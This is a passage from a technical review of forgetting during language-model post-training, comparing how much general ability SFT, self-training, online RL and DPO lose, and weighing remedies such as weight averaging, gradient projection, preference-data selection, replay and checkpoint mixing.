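- there are finitely many possible answers, each with a reward of 0 or 1
- the model's possible policies form an exponential family (a mathematically convenient class of distributions), and each gives every answer some probability
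- at least one of these policies is always correct
- each refit is exact, or the errors shrink fast enough to have a finite sum.

The second and third assumptions contradict each other whenever a wrong answer exists, since a policy that gives every answer some probability will sometimes be wrong. The theorem therefore makes sense only as a statement about a limit. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally don't form an exponential family, which may prevent exact convergence.

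The fourth assumption matters even in the three-answer example. Real online RL takes a small step and samples again, without completing the refit. If the policy has one adjustable number per answer, small policy-gradient steps raise the likelier right answer faster than the other one. By the time accuracy reaches 99%, the two right answers have probabilities of 82% and 17%. In the closest policy with that accuracy, they would have 59% and 40%. The KL is therefore 0.76 nats instead of 0.64. Online RL stays fairly close to the starting policy here but doesn't find the closest solution.

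Under the theorem, online RL also has no advantage over self-training. If the model can represent any distribution and refits exactly, the first round of self-training reaches the closest policy, and later rounds change nothing.

### Does KL predict forgetting?

The other half of the argument is that a smaller KL means less forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on a small network. They first trained it on two tasks together, telling even handwritten digits from odd ones and recognising items of clothing, with only 500 images for each task. They then fine-tuned it on the digit task alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. In the digit task, the network answered with a digit, and any even digit counted as correct for an even image. In the first stage, even images were labelled with random even digits and odd images with random odd ones. For fine-tuning, one version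 of SFT labelled every even image 0 and every odd image 1. Another chose at random between 0 and 4 for even images and between 1 and 5 for odd ones.

On the digit images, a quadratic function of KL(π₀ ‖ π) explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across roughly 500 models per method, including checkpoints. Online RL and both kinds of SFT fell on the same curve, which suggests that KL captures something the methods have in common. A correlation within one method would prove little, because longer training could raise both KL and forgetting.

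Other measures of change did worse in the same experiment:

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(π₀ ‖ π) | 0.96 |
| KL(π ‖ π₀) | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Squared distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Total absolute weight change | 0.34 |

Shenfeld and colleagues also checked an earlier suggestion that online RL changes fewer weights than SFT. In their runs, the RL updates were sparse because a low-precision number format rounded small changes to zero. At higher precision, the updates were no longer sparse, and the trained models performed just as well.

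In the language-model experiments, the same kind of curve had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the looser fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. They don't explain why a large shift on the new task disrupts old abilities, and they didn't test the largest models.

The relationship and the theorem use opposite directions of KL, and the two can differ greatly. In the three-answer example, a policy that never gives the wrong answer has an infinite KL(π₀ ‖ π) but a finite KL(π ‖ π₀). But among policies with equal accuracy, both are lowest when the right answers keep their original proportions, so the difference probably matters little when comparing methods at equal reward.

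### The labels that beat online RL

In the most direct test, Shenfeld and colleagues changed the labels instead of the algorithm. For each digit image, they calculated which always-correct output distribution was closest to the starting network's, and drew SFT labels from it. SFT on these "oracle" labels forgot less than online RL. When they ran SFT on outputs from a network already trained with RL, it matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting. Both results suggest that forgetting depends more on what a model learns to output than on which algorithm trains it.

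The oracle result counts against online RL, though. The closest always-correct distribution consists of the starting network's own right answers in their original proportions, which is what one-round self-training samples from. So an ideal form of one-round self-training had a lower tax than online RL in this small experiment, whereas one-round self-training had a much higher tax in the language models that Chen and colleagues trained.

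The number of possible answers probably explains the difference. The digit network has only ten possible answers, so sampled labels can represent its probabilities well. A written solution of several hundred words might have a starting probability of e⁻⁵⁰. If a model learns to reproduce that solution nearly every time, its KL on that prompt is about 50 nats, even though the model wrote the solution itself. Chen and colleagues gave their self-trained models only a handful of answers per prompt, so they could drift towards particular wordings. On this view, fresh samples help because they keep the model from memorising a few of its own answers.

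### Forward and reverse KL

Chen and colleagues offer another explanation of the difference between SFT and online RL, based on how each trains the policy π towards an ideal policy π*. SFT on samples from π* minimises the forward KL, KL(π* ‖ π). Online RL with a KL penalty minimises the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π*), where π* is the best policy for the penalised objective.

Forward KL is high when the policy rarely produces something that π* produces often, so minimising it spreads the policy over everything π* produces. Reverse KL is high when the policy often produces something that π* rarely produces. A policy can keep reverse KL fairly low by concentrating on one part of what π* produces. By this reasoning, online RL should forget more than SFT, but in the experiments it forgot less.

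To resolve the puzzle, Chen and colleagues simulated a policy whose outputs are numbers on a line. The target distribution had two bell-shaped humps. The hump around −3 held 75% of the probability and represented old knowledge, and the hump around 3.5 held the other 25% and represented the new task. They scored the policy's coverage of each hump from 0 to 1 and compared the methods once coverage of the new hump had risen by 0.9.

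When the policy had one hump, fitting the new task meant moving that hump away from the old knowledge. Forward KL, which represents SFT here, lost 0.64 of the old coverage, slightly less than the 0.70 lost with reverse KL. The ranking reversed when the policy started with two humps, one near the old knowledge and a spare one at 0.5. Training with reverse KL moved the spare hump to the new task and left the old one largely intact, while training with forward KL lost 0.12 of the old coverage.

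A pretrained language model is probably more like the policy with two humps, since it can already produce many kinds of output. But the spare hump only prevents forgetting if it starts close enough to the new task. When Chen and colleagues moved it further away, training with reverse KL began to cause forgetting too. That fits what Luo and colleagues found, which was substantial forgetting when they used online RL to train models on tasks the models were initially bad at.

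The simulation also had a learning-rate problem like the one in self-training. With forward KL, the model forgot at a learning rate of 0.15 and failed to learn the new task at 0.01, the rate that worked for reverse KL.

### What the mixture theorems add

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turned the two-hump picture into theorems. Their policy puts a weight w on an old component and 1 − w on a new one. If the components don't overlap, the forward KL for SFT on new examples only is

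KL(new ‖ π) = −log(1 − w) + KL(new ‖ the policy's new component).

The first term is 1.39 at w = 0.75 and falls to zero as w does. SFT therefore keeps removing weight from the old component until none is left, even if the model initially represented both components perfectly.

For online RL, they use a target that gives the old component a weight a. The reverse KL then includes the term

w · log(w/a) + (1 − w) · log((1 − w)/(1 − a)),

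which is zero only when w = a, so the best policy keeps the old component. Training could still distort that component, but for bell curves of equal width, the distorting pull is limited by a factor of e^(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. This factor is 0.61 at a distance of 2 and 0.01 at a distance of 6.

The comparison between SFT and online RL changes the target as well as the direction of KL. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Balasubramanian co-wrote, points out that SFT aims at the new behaviour alone, while online RL aims at a mixture that already contains the old behaviour. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that if old examples make up a share λ of the SFT data, the old component ends with weight λ. Reverse KL towards the new component alone would wipe out the old one, just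 as SFT on new examples alone does. The result therefore depends on the target, and the theorems don't show that reverse KL protects old abilities by itself.

With a KL penalty, online RL has a suitable target, because the best policy is a reweighted version of the starting one. But the models that Shenfeld and colleagues trained with GRPO forgot little without a penalty, so these theorems can't be the whole explanation. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also prove that training on nearly current samples isn't always enough to prevent forgetting. TTT-Discover, a recent method that trains on such samples, can lose the old component to one with a higher reward if its KL penalty is too weak.

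Sampling noise is another way practice differs from the theorems. If the old component has a weight of 1%, a batch of 64 outputs has a 53% chance of containing none from it. An update from such a batch gets no direct signal to preserve the old behaviour.

The mixture also leaves out prompts. Translating a French sentence and solving a chemistry problem are responses to different prompts, so a language model doesn't have to divide probability between them. Training on chemistry can still damage translation because the same weights handle both, and a single distribution over outputs can't represent that interference.

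### Limits on the loss from an old task's KL

KL does put a mathematical limit on forgetting if researchers measure it on the right prompts. Suppose a held-out test gives every output a score between 0 and 1. The average score can't change by more than the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outputs. Pinsker's inequality bounds that distance in turn:

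|M(π₀) − M(π)| ≤ √(KL / 2).

If the KL on the test's prompts is 0.02 nats, the score can change by at most 10 points out of 100. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, which is the full range of the score.

Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, give a version with √(2 · KL), which allows 20 points for the same 0.02 nats. Their proof uses twice the total variation distance where once would be enough. Luo and colleagues prove a version for long outputs. For answers of up to H tokens, an average KL of D per token, and a reward whose highest and lowest values differ by B, the change in average reward is at most

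B · √(H · D / 2).

For 500-token answers and a reward between 0 and 1, an average KL of only 0.00004 nats per token allows a loss of 10 points.

Both bounds use the KL on the old task's prompts, but Shenfeld and colleagues measure it on the new task's prompts, so a small KL in their measurements does not guarantee a small KL on the old task.

Luo and colleagues argue that KL on the new task is a good substitute for KL on earlier tasks only when the tasks' prompts are similar. Their experiments fit this, since penalising KL on the current task did not reliably reduce forgetting. When they measured KL on earlier tasks' prompts, their own method, which forgot less, had a much lower KL than GSPO.

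These limits are worst cases, and the actual loss can be far smaller. A model that rephrases all its correct answers might have a KL of many nats and lose no accuracy. The relationship between KL and forgetting holds only if changes on the new task affect old tasks in a fairly regular way, and the inequality gives no reason to expect that.

### Where the relationship breaks down

Chen and colleagues checked the relationship in their own models, estimating KL(π₀ ‖ π) from 100 examples of the target task. The table shows the KL, followed by the tax in percentage points.

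| Model and target task | One-round self-training | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1,254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

GRPO had the lowest KL and the lowest tax in every row, as the theory predicts. But of the two fine-tuning methods, the one with the higher KL had the lower tax in all four rows. The order matched the theory's prediction only on the third task, IFEval. Across all the models, methods and tasks that Chen and colleagues tested, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, which they call moderate.

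Comparisons between tasks are even less reliable. GRPO on Countdown gave the Llama model a KL of 70.6 and no tax, while one-round self-training on MMLU gave the Qwen model a KL of 3.0 and a tax of 14 points. Answer length could explain some of this difference, because the KL of a whole output adds up over its tokens. A developer therefore can't tell from KL alone how much a model has forgotten.

Khan and colleagues also found that forgetting rose with KL from the starting model. Their SFT methods mostly scored high on both, while GRPO and their own method, which trains on outputs from earlier checkpoints, scored low on both. KL seems to separate methods that forget a lot from those that forget little, but it is much worse at ranking the methods that forget a lot.

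Khan and colleagues propose another cause, a mismatch that grows as SFT keeps pulling a changing model towards fixed labels. They measured the mismatch by the model's loss on held-out example answers. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics, this loss was lowest at step 1,000 and more than doubled by step 5,000. Accuracy on a science test fell from 66.9% to 45.2% over the whole run, but it had already reached 52.3% at step 1,000. About two-thirds of the drop therefore came while the measured mismatch was still shrinking, so a growing mismatch can't explain that part.

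### Learning a teacher's style

Liang and colleagues suggest a more specific way SFT could do damage. "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all correct answers to 2 + 2, but a teacher may strongly prefer one of them. SFT trains the model to copy that preference, while a reward for correctness gives all three the same score. They ask whether learning a style can make the model fail questions it could already answer.

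They studied a simple model that chooses between two meanings, each of which it can express in several styles. It scores every expression and outputs the one with the highest score. Suppose the right answer to a question is "no". The "no" expressions all score 1.2, and the two "yes" expressions score 1.0. SFT on other questions then favours one way of writing "yes", raising its score to 1.5 and lowering the other's to 0.5. The average for "yes" is still 1.0, but its highest-scoring expression now beats every "no", so the model gives the wrong answer.

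Liang and colleagues prove that, for the same model and prompt, online RL moves the average scores of the two meanings in the same direction as SFT. The RL step equals the SFT step multiplied by the probability that the model already gives to the right meaning. If the model starts with no preferred style, RL never introduces one, but SFT teaches it the teacher's. The preference learned through SFT depends on features common in the new task's prompts, so it also affects old prompts that share those features.

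They prove that when training starts from a perfect model, SFT makes errors on both the old and the new task for some period of training, while RL makes none. This result requires that the model's representations of the new task's prompts do not average to zero, and that the teacher's style preference is stronger for one meaning than for the other. In simulations with eight tasks, the gap between exact SFT and RL updates disappeared when the teacher had no preferred style.

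The theory assumes that every task has the same rule for right answers and that the output is a single token. It also predicts that SFT's errors eventually disappear if training continues with small enough steps, but the science score in Khan and colleagues' experiment was still falling at step 5,000. Style therefore can't easily account for all the forgetting in real language models.

The assumption that the model starts without a preferred style is also unrealistic, especially for a chat model. If the model is already more likely to use one expression, RL's updates strengthen that tendency, as they did in the three-answer example. RL does avoid training the model to copy a different style from another source, but so does self-training, because the model's own answers are already in its style. The style account therefore explains why SFT on a larger model's answers has a high tax, but not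 why one-round self-training does. The small number of samples is a better explanation for that.

### What changes with a learned reward model?

Most of this theory relies on a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones. A learned reward model gives graded scores, so one answer usually scores higher than all the others. Among all policies with the same average reward, the closest to π₀ in KL(π ‖ π₀) is still the reweighted policy that multiplies each starting probability by e^(r/β). But with graded scores, increasing the average reward requires a larger KL even after every answer is good.

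Suppose a reward model scores the three answers 0, 1 and 1.2. At β = 0.1, the best policy gives the last answer 83% of the time, and its KL divergence from the starting model is 1.09 nats. As β approaches zero, the divergence approaches 1.61 nats, the value for always giving the last answer. If both right answers scored 1, a policy could earn the full reward with a divergence of 0.69 nats. A small and possibly meaningless difference in score can therefore remove much of online RL's theoretical advantage.

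Staying close to the starting policy also doesn't protect against a faulty reward model. Suppose the policy gives a wrong answer 50% of the time and two right answers 30% and 20% of the time. If a judge accepts the wrong answer and the 30% right answer but rejects the other, rejection sampling produces the wrong answer 62.5% of the time. The KL from the starting policy is only 0.22 nats, but accuracy has fallen from 50% to 37.5%. Online RL and self-training would both be training towards the wrong set of answers, and drawing fresh samples wouldn't correct the judge.

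The style theory is also less favourable to online RL when the reward model is learned, because its proof requires a reward that doesn't depend on style, and learned reward models often score long or confident answers higher. Online RL would then learn a style from the reward model, much as SFT learns one from a teacher. Kim and Seo's PPO run that rewarded only length had a very high tax, and may be an extreme example of this. Liang and colleagues corrupted the reward in their simulation and found that exact RL updates still caused little forgetting. A reward that consistently favours one style would be a harder test, because its errors all push in the same direction.

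The bounds based on the old task's KL still hold with a learned reward, since they depend on the held-out score, not the training reward. The relationship between new-task KL and forgetting is much less certain, because the experiments behind it used answers that a program could check. Gao and colleagues had already warned against using KL to compare methods that optimise a learned reward. Even a much stronger KL penalty did not fully restore InstructGPT's reading comprehension, which is another reason for doubt.

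## What lowers the tax, and at what cost in reward?

Averaging the model's weights from before and after alignment is the simplest remedy that has worked across several kinds of training. It needs no further training, but it can give up a lot of reward. Gradient projection and selecting preference data kept more of the gain in the studies that introduced them, though only with SFT or DPO. Any of these remedies is worth using only if it does better than early stopping.

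### Averaging the models from before and after training

Lin and colleagues took the weights θ₀ of the instruction-tuned model and the weights θ of the same model after preference training, and mixed them:

θ_avg = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ, with α between 0 and 1.

If training moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.60, α = 0.2 sets it to 0.52. A developer can try many values of α after a single training run and measure the reward and tax at each.

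The alternatives tested against averaging were early stopping, penalties on weight changes, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights instead of the full model. Averaging had a better Pareto frontier than nearly all of them. A comparison with a KL penalty in PPO led to a similar conclusion.

Replay, which mixes old training data into the new training, also did worse on two of the three groups of tests, even with four times as much pretraining text as preference data. That text was only about 0.01% of the model's original training data, so it probably left many abilities unprotected. PPO-ptx, which worked well for InstructGPT, is also a form of replay.

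It isn't obvious that averaging two sets of weights should produce a good model at all. Lin and colleagues explain it with a simplified classifier that relies on n features, each of which fails with probability p. Its accuracy rises with (1 − p)√n. If two such classifiers do similar tasks and share s of their features, averaging them multiplies this quantity by

√( 2n / (n + s) ).

The factor is 1.41 when the two models share no features and 1 when they share all of them. So averaging helps most when the models do similar tasks using different features, because those features are less likely to fail together. It doesn't bring this gain when the tasks have nothing in common.

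Different language tasks probably overlap most in a model's early layers, which handle basics such as representing words. Lin and colleagues tested this by splitting OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three blocks and averaging one block at a time. Averaging only the first eight layers improved both the reward and the held-out scores. This fits the theory, although it describes a one-layer classifier.

### A separate ratio for each block of layers

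This result led them to heterogeneous model averaging (HMA), which gives each block its own ratio. The developer fixes the average ratio α, then searches for the combination with the highest reward:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ], subject to (α₁ + α₂ + α₃) / 3 = α.

The search doesn't use held-out scores. Fixing the average ratio is meant to keep forgetting roughly constant while the reward rises. HMA did better than ordinary averaging with both self-training and DPO. Its advantage shrank with six or nine blocks instead of three, because the extra ratios let the search raise the reward in ways that lowered reading comprehension.

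Lin and colleagues also applied HMA to two public chat models, using an average ratio of 0.2 for Zephyr-7B-β. They measured how often each model's answers beat those of a competing GPT-4 model, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Win rate | Reading | Common sense | French to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10% | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| Zephyr-7B-β with HMA | 9.32% | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
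| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma with HMA | 11.5% | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

Every score rose, so the remedy does not appear to have reduced reward. But the win rates come from only 805 prompts, and differences of 0.2 and 1.2 points could be chance. The recommended ratio of 0.2 is also surprising, because under the formula it keeps only a fifth of the change from training. A developer should try several ratios before relying on this one, especially as averaging had a much larger downside in the safety experiments described below.

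### Returning to an average during training

*Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (2023) brings averaging into online RL itself. The method keeps a running average of the policy's recent weights alongside the policy:

1. After each update, move the running average a little towards the current policy.
2. At regular intervals, replace the policy with the running average.
3. Reset the running average to the starting model, and continue training.

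Each reset undoes some of the drift, and the policy recovers quickly because the running average already contains part of what it had learned. The paper reports higher reward with less drift in the same number of steps, without a KL penalty in the objective. The tests were a small translation benchmark, a task of writing positive film reviews, and a technical question-answering chatbot based on LLaMA-7B.

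In Lin and colleagues' comparison, which included a moving-average method by the same lead author, ordinary averaging beat nearly every other method. It is also easier to adopt because it works on an already trained model.

### Penalties on change

DPO has a built-in form of the KL penalty, and β sets its strength. Kim and colleagues tested β values from 0.01 to 0.5 and found that raising β generally preserved more general ability but reduced the alignment gain. Developers can therefore use the penalty to choose how much general ability to give up for alignment, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the loss for a given gain.

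The usual penalty measures change only on the new task's prompts. To protect old tasks without storing their prompts, Luo and colleagues penalise changes to particular weights, a method they call continual policy optimisation (CPO). After each task, it finds the weights that moved most and adds them to a protected set S. The loss for the next task is

L = L_RL + (λ / |S|) · Σ |θₖ − θₖ,old|, summed over the weights k in S.

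CPO is based on the idea that a weight that moved a lot during a task probably matters to that task. It was tested on the sequence of five visual tasks that had caused substantial forgetting with GRPO and GSPO. With the 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy straight after learning each task was 69.7% for CPO and 70.1% for GSPO. By the end of the sequence, it was 67.3% for CPO and 55.9% for GSPO. CPO therefore prevented most of the forgetting with almost no loss of accuracy on the new tasks.

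The choice of weights and the form of the penalty both mattered. Protecting a random set of the same size gave a final accuracy of 56.2%. Penalising the squared changes instead of their absolute values gave 57.4%, probably because a squared penalty is weak for small changes, and many of these can add up.

On 11 other benchmarks, CPO raised the same model's average from 59.5% to 64.3%, an alignment bonus of 4.8 points, although accuracy on one of them, RealWorldQA (everyday scenes), fell from 68.2% to 49.4%. The protected set is empty during the first task, so CPO does nothing until the second. This limits its use in ordinary alignment training, which often has only one RL stage. A developer could fill the set using weight changes from instruction tuning, but Luo and colleagues didn't test that.

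### Removing the harmful part of an update

A penalty discourages all movement of the weights it covers. Gradient projection instead blocks movement in chosen directions. Sun and colleagues compute the gradient gᵢ of the loss on a small set of general examples, such as questions that test truthfulness. For a small weight change Δθ, the loss on those examples changes by about

⟨gᵢ, Δθ⟩,

the inner product of the two. If it is zero, the update leaves the loss unchanged to a first approximation. The method therefore removes from the safety gradient g every component that lies along the general gradients:

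g_new = g − Σ ⟨g, uⱼ⟩ · uⱼ,

where the uⱼ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the general gradients. In a model with two weights, suppose the safety gradient is (3, 4) and the general gradient points along (1, 0). The projected gradient is (0, 4). At the same step size, it lowers the safety loss by 16/25 as much as the original would, which is the price of leaving the general loss alone. The projection also removes overlap that would have improved general ability, so it can prevent a bonus as well as a tax.

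Sun and colleagues tested projection on safety training that used SFT followed by DPO. The table shows their reported scores, in points, averaged over four safety tests and six other tests.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: safety gain | Qwen2.5-7B: tax | Llama-3.1-8B: safety gain | Llama-3.1-8B: tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 32.6 | 5.1 | 17.0 | 6.3 |
| Weight averaging | 21.8 | 2.4 | 10.0 | 1.1 |
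| LoRA | 33.5 | 14.1 | 17.4 | 16.6 |
| General data mixed in | 18.0 | 2.9 | 6.5 | 1.3 |
| Gradient projection | 32.0 | 1.9 | 17.3 | 1.4 |

Projection kept nearly all the safety gain and removed most of the tax. Averaging also lowered the tax, as did mixing in general data, but both lost between a third and two-thirds of the safety gain. LoRA more than doubled the tax, so training fewer weights does not guarantee less forgetting.

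Results are reported for only one setting of each remedy. A different ratio could have given averaging a larger safety gain, but it probably still would have done worse than projection. On a straight line between the results for averaging and no remedy, a safety gain of 32 points for Qwen would come with a tax of about 5, well above projection's 1.9. However, the averages hide some losses. On WildChat, one of the safety tests, Llama scored 59.4 without a remedy and 45.8 with projection.

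Projection protects only what the general examples cover. In DPO runs with Qwen, using a truthfulness gradient alone restored most of the lost score on a factual test but did little for helpfulness. Using separate gradients for the two worked better than merging their data into one, and about 100 to 200 examples per gradient were enough. The general gradients also go out of date as the model changes. When Sun and colleagues never recomputed them, the factual score was no better than with ordinary DPO.

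This recomputation slows training. SFT took 1 hour 49 minutes without a remedy, 2 hours 56 minutes with projection and 4 hours 5 minutes with general data mixed in. Projection could in principle apply to any gradient, including one from online RL, but Sun and colleagues tested it only with SFT and DPO.

### Choosing which preferences to train on

A developer can also leave the algorithm alone and remove the most damaging data. Kim and colleagues looked for such data with three measurements on each pair of preferred and rejected answers. The most informative one was the starting model's own preference:

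margin = log π₀(preferred | x) / length − log π₀(rejected | x) / length,

where each length is that of the answer in question. If the margin is large and positive, the model already agrees with the human choice, so the pair teaches it little but still changes its weights. If the margin is large and negative, overturning the model's preference takes a big change. The other two measurements were the difference in length between the answers and the similarity of their vocabulary to general benchmark questions.

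To test each measurement, they sorted the pairs by risk, divided them into fifths and trained Llama-3.1-8B on each fifth separately.

| Sorted by | Lowest risk: gain | Lowest risk: tax | Highest risk: gain | Highest risk: tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 3.33 | 0.08 | 1.75 | 3.48 |
| Difference in length | 3.20 | 0.38 | 3.12 | 2.19 |
| Similarity to general text | 3.80 | 0.95 | 1.67 | 0.85 |

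Pairs with extreme margins caused a high tax, and the model learned less from them. Similarity to general text affected the gain but hardly changed the tax. This casts doubt on Kim and colleagues' explanation that similar text interferes with general abilities, although measuring similarity is still useful for choosing data.

The BALIGN method combines the three measurements into one risk score and trains on the safest 5% of pairs. For Llama on helpfulness, this gave a gain of 4.61 points and a tax of 0.86, while training on every pair gave a gain of 3.76 and a tax of 5.35. On harmlessness, the gain was 10.82 and the tax 0.93, compared with 8.67 and 5.42 for every pair. The pattern was similar for Qwen2.5-7B, with taxes of 0.38 and 0.13. The selected pairs also beat a random 5% on both gain and tax in all four cases, so using less data doesn't explain the whole benefit.

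These results may be somewhat optimistic, because Kim and colleagues tuned the method on separate questions from the same benchmarks they used to measure the tax. The method might protect other abilities less. It also depends on fixed pairs of answers, so it would need changes to work with online RL or self-training.

### Replaying the model's own answers

Replay normally uses the original answers to old prompts. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses answers generated by the latest model. The highest-scoring answers are mixed into the SFT data for the next task. One version scores answers with the old task's metric. Another uses the average log-probability that the model gives its answer, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

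They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on eight tasks in sequence, replaying an amount of old data equal to 1% of each new dataset.

| Method | Final accuracy | Average loss on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT without replay | 55.02% | 13.93 |
| Replay of original answers | 62.57% | 4.27 |
| On-policy replay, scored by task metric | 65.45% | 2.29 |
| On-policy replay, scored by confidence | 65.11% | 2.08 |

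On-policy replay halved the remaining forgetting and ended with higher accuracy, so the model didn't forget less simply by learning less. Its accuracy advantage depended on the small replay budget. With 10% replay, replaying the original answers gave a final accuracy of 66.08%, slightly above the 65.92% from the model's own answers, which still caused less forgetting.

Fresh samples alone were not enough to reduce forgetting. When Chen, Zhu and colleagues replayed the lowest-scoring answers at the 10% budget, forgetting rose from 0.65 points to 3.47, worse than the 1.37 points with original answers. This suggests that the quality of the answers matters more than their source, since the answers behind the first two figures came from the same model and differed only in score. Their abstract, however, cites the result as evidence for the reverse. Scoring answers by confidence is also risky on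 tasks where the model is confidently wrong. On one set of arithmetic problems, the confidence version scored 59.6%, below the 65.0% for ordinary replay.

The method suits a developer who knows which old tasks to protect and still has the prompts for those tasks. These conditions are harder to meet in alignment training, where the abilities at risk include almost everything the model learned in pretraining.

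### Learning from earlier checkpoints

Trajectory-mixed supervision (TMS), the method of Khan and colleagues, needs neither old prompts nor a reward. It trains the model twice:

1. Run ordinary SFT and save ten checkpoints along the way.
2. Have every checkpoint answer each training prompt.
3. Return to the starting model and train it on a mixture of 25% original answers and 75% checkpoint answers.

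The checkpoint answers are closer to what the model would write, and they include several solutions to the same problem. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 46.0% to 64.6% with SFT, 64.9% with TMS and 65.4% with GRPO. On a science test outside the training data, accuracy fell from 84.1% to 53.2% with SFT, but only to 83.1% with TMS and 83.8% with GRPO. TMS therefore kept SFT's gain on MATH and removed almost all of the tax on the science test.

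SFT on outputs from the starting model alone gave 60.4% on MATH and 64.2% on the science test. Khan and colleagues conclude that mixing checkpoints is essential. Variety in the answers may explain part of the difference, since ten checkpoints can supply ten different answers to each prompt. Training on ten answers per prompt from the starting model would help separate the two explanations.

TMS doesn't need a reward model or answer checker, but it adds a second training run and ten sets of generated answers. It also can't learn from a reward when good example answers aren't available, so it can replace SFT more easily than it can replace RLHF.

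### When the model teaches itself

On-policy self-distillation is meant to combine fresh samples with more detailed feedback than a single reward. It works like other distillation on the student's own text, except that the teacher is a copy of the student given extra information, such as a correct solution.

*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared one such method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), with GRPO. Training on mathematics with SDPO raised the score on a competition test from 32.7% to 56.4%, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. But SDPO also had a larger tax, lowering the score on logic puzzles from 81.6% to 74.5%, while GRPO lowered it only to 80.8%.

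The losses accumulated when the model was trained on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. By the end, SDPO's mathematics score had fallen back to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before training. GRPO finished above the starting model in every category.

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a teacher that has seen a particular solution favours that solution's reasoning and format, even when other answers are equally good. Training the student to match this teacher moves it further from the starting policy, measured by KL, than success requires. They prove that this extra KL is zero only if the teacher's targets match, at every token, those of the equally successful policy closest to the starting policy.

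The teacher's stability matters too. In the worst version, the teacher moved 5% of the way towards the student after every update, and the model collapsed during the sequence of tasks. On mathematics training alone, moving the teacher 40% of the way every ten steps instead raised average accuracy over five tests from 65.3% to 71.8%, even though both schedules move the teacher by about the same amount over ten steps (1 − 0.95¹⁰ is 0.40). The paper doesn't report whether less frequent updates also prevent the collapse over several tasks.

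Weight averaging recovered some of the loss. Keeping half of the weight change, and only its 16 strongest directions in each weight matrix, raised the logic score from 74.5% to 79.4% but lowered the competition score from 56.4% to 50.2%, which is still above GRPO's.

Self-distillation can also have the opposite problem, where the tax is low partly because the model hasn't learned the new task. In Chen, Zhu and colleagues' experiments, a related method called SDFT lost only 1.00 point on earlier tasks, less than any kind of replay at the 1% budget. But it scored 27.8% on summarising meetings, compared with 59.7% for ordinary replay, because its teacher kept the model too close to its old behaviour.

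### Which remedy fits which training?

The table shows where these studies tested each remedy, rather than everywhere it could work. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Remedy | Tested with | Old or general data needed | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | self-training, PPO, DPO, SFT | none | about 8 |
| Elastic Reset | online RL | none | 7 |
| CPO | online RL | none | 8 |
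| Gradient projection | SFT, DPO | a few hundred general examples | 8 |
| Preference-data selection | DPO | a sample of general questions | 8 |
| On-policy replay | SFT | old prompts, and answers for some versions | 8 |
| TMS | SFT | none | 8 |

Only weight averaging has been tried with both online RL and self-training. On-policy replay should carry over easily to self-training because self-training uses the same loss as SFT. CPO's penalty could also be added to that loss, but its rule for choosing weights relies on an argument about policy gradients, so the rule might work less well there.

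None of these remedies has results here for a model much larger than 8 billion parameters. PPO-ptx has results at 175 billion, but it needs pretraining text that most users of open models can't obtain. A developer of a larger model could start with weight averaging, since several ratios can be evaluated without further training and the original weights remain available if the reward falls too far.
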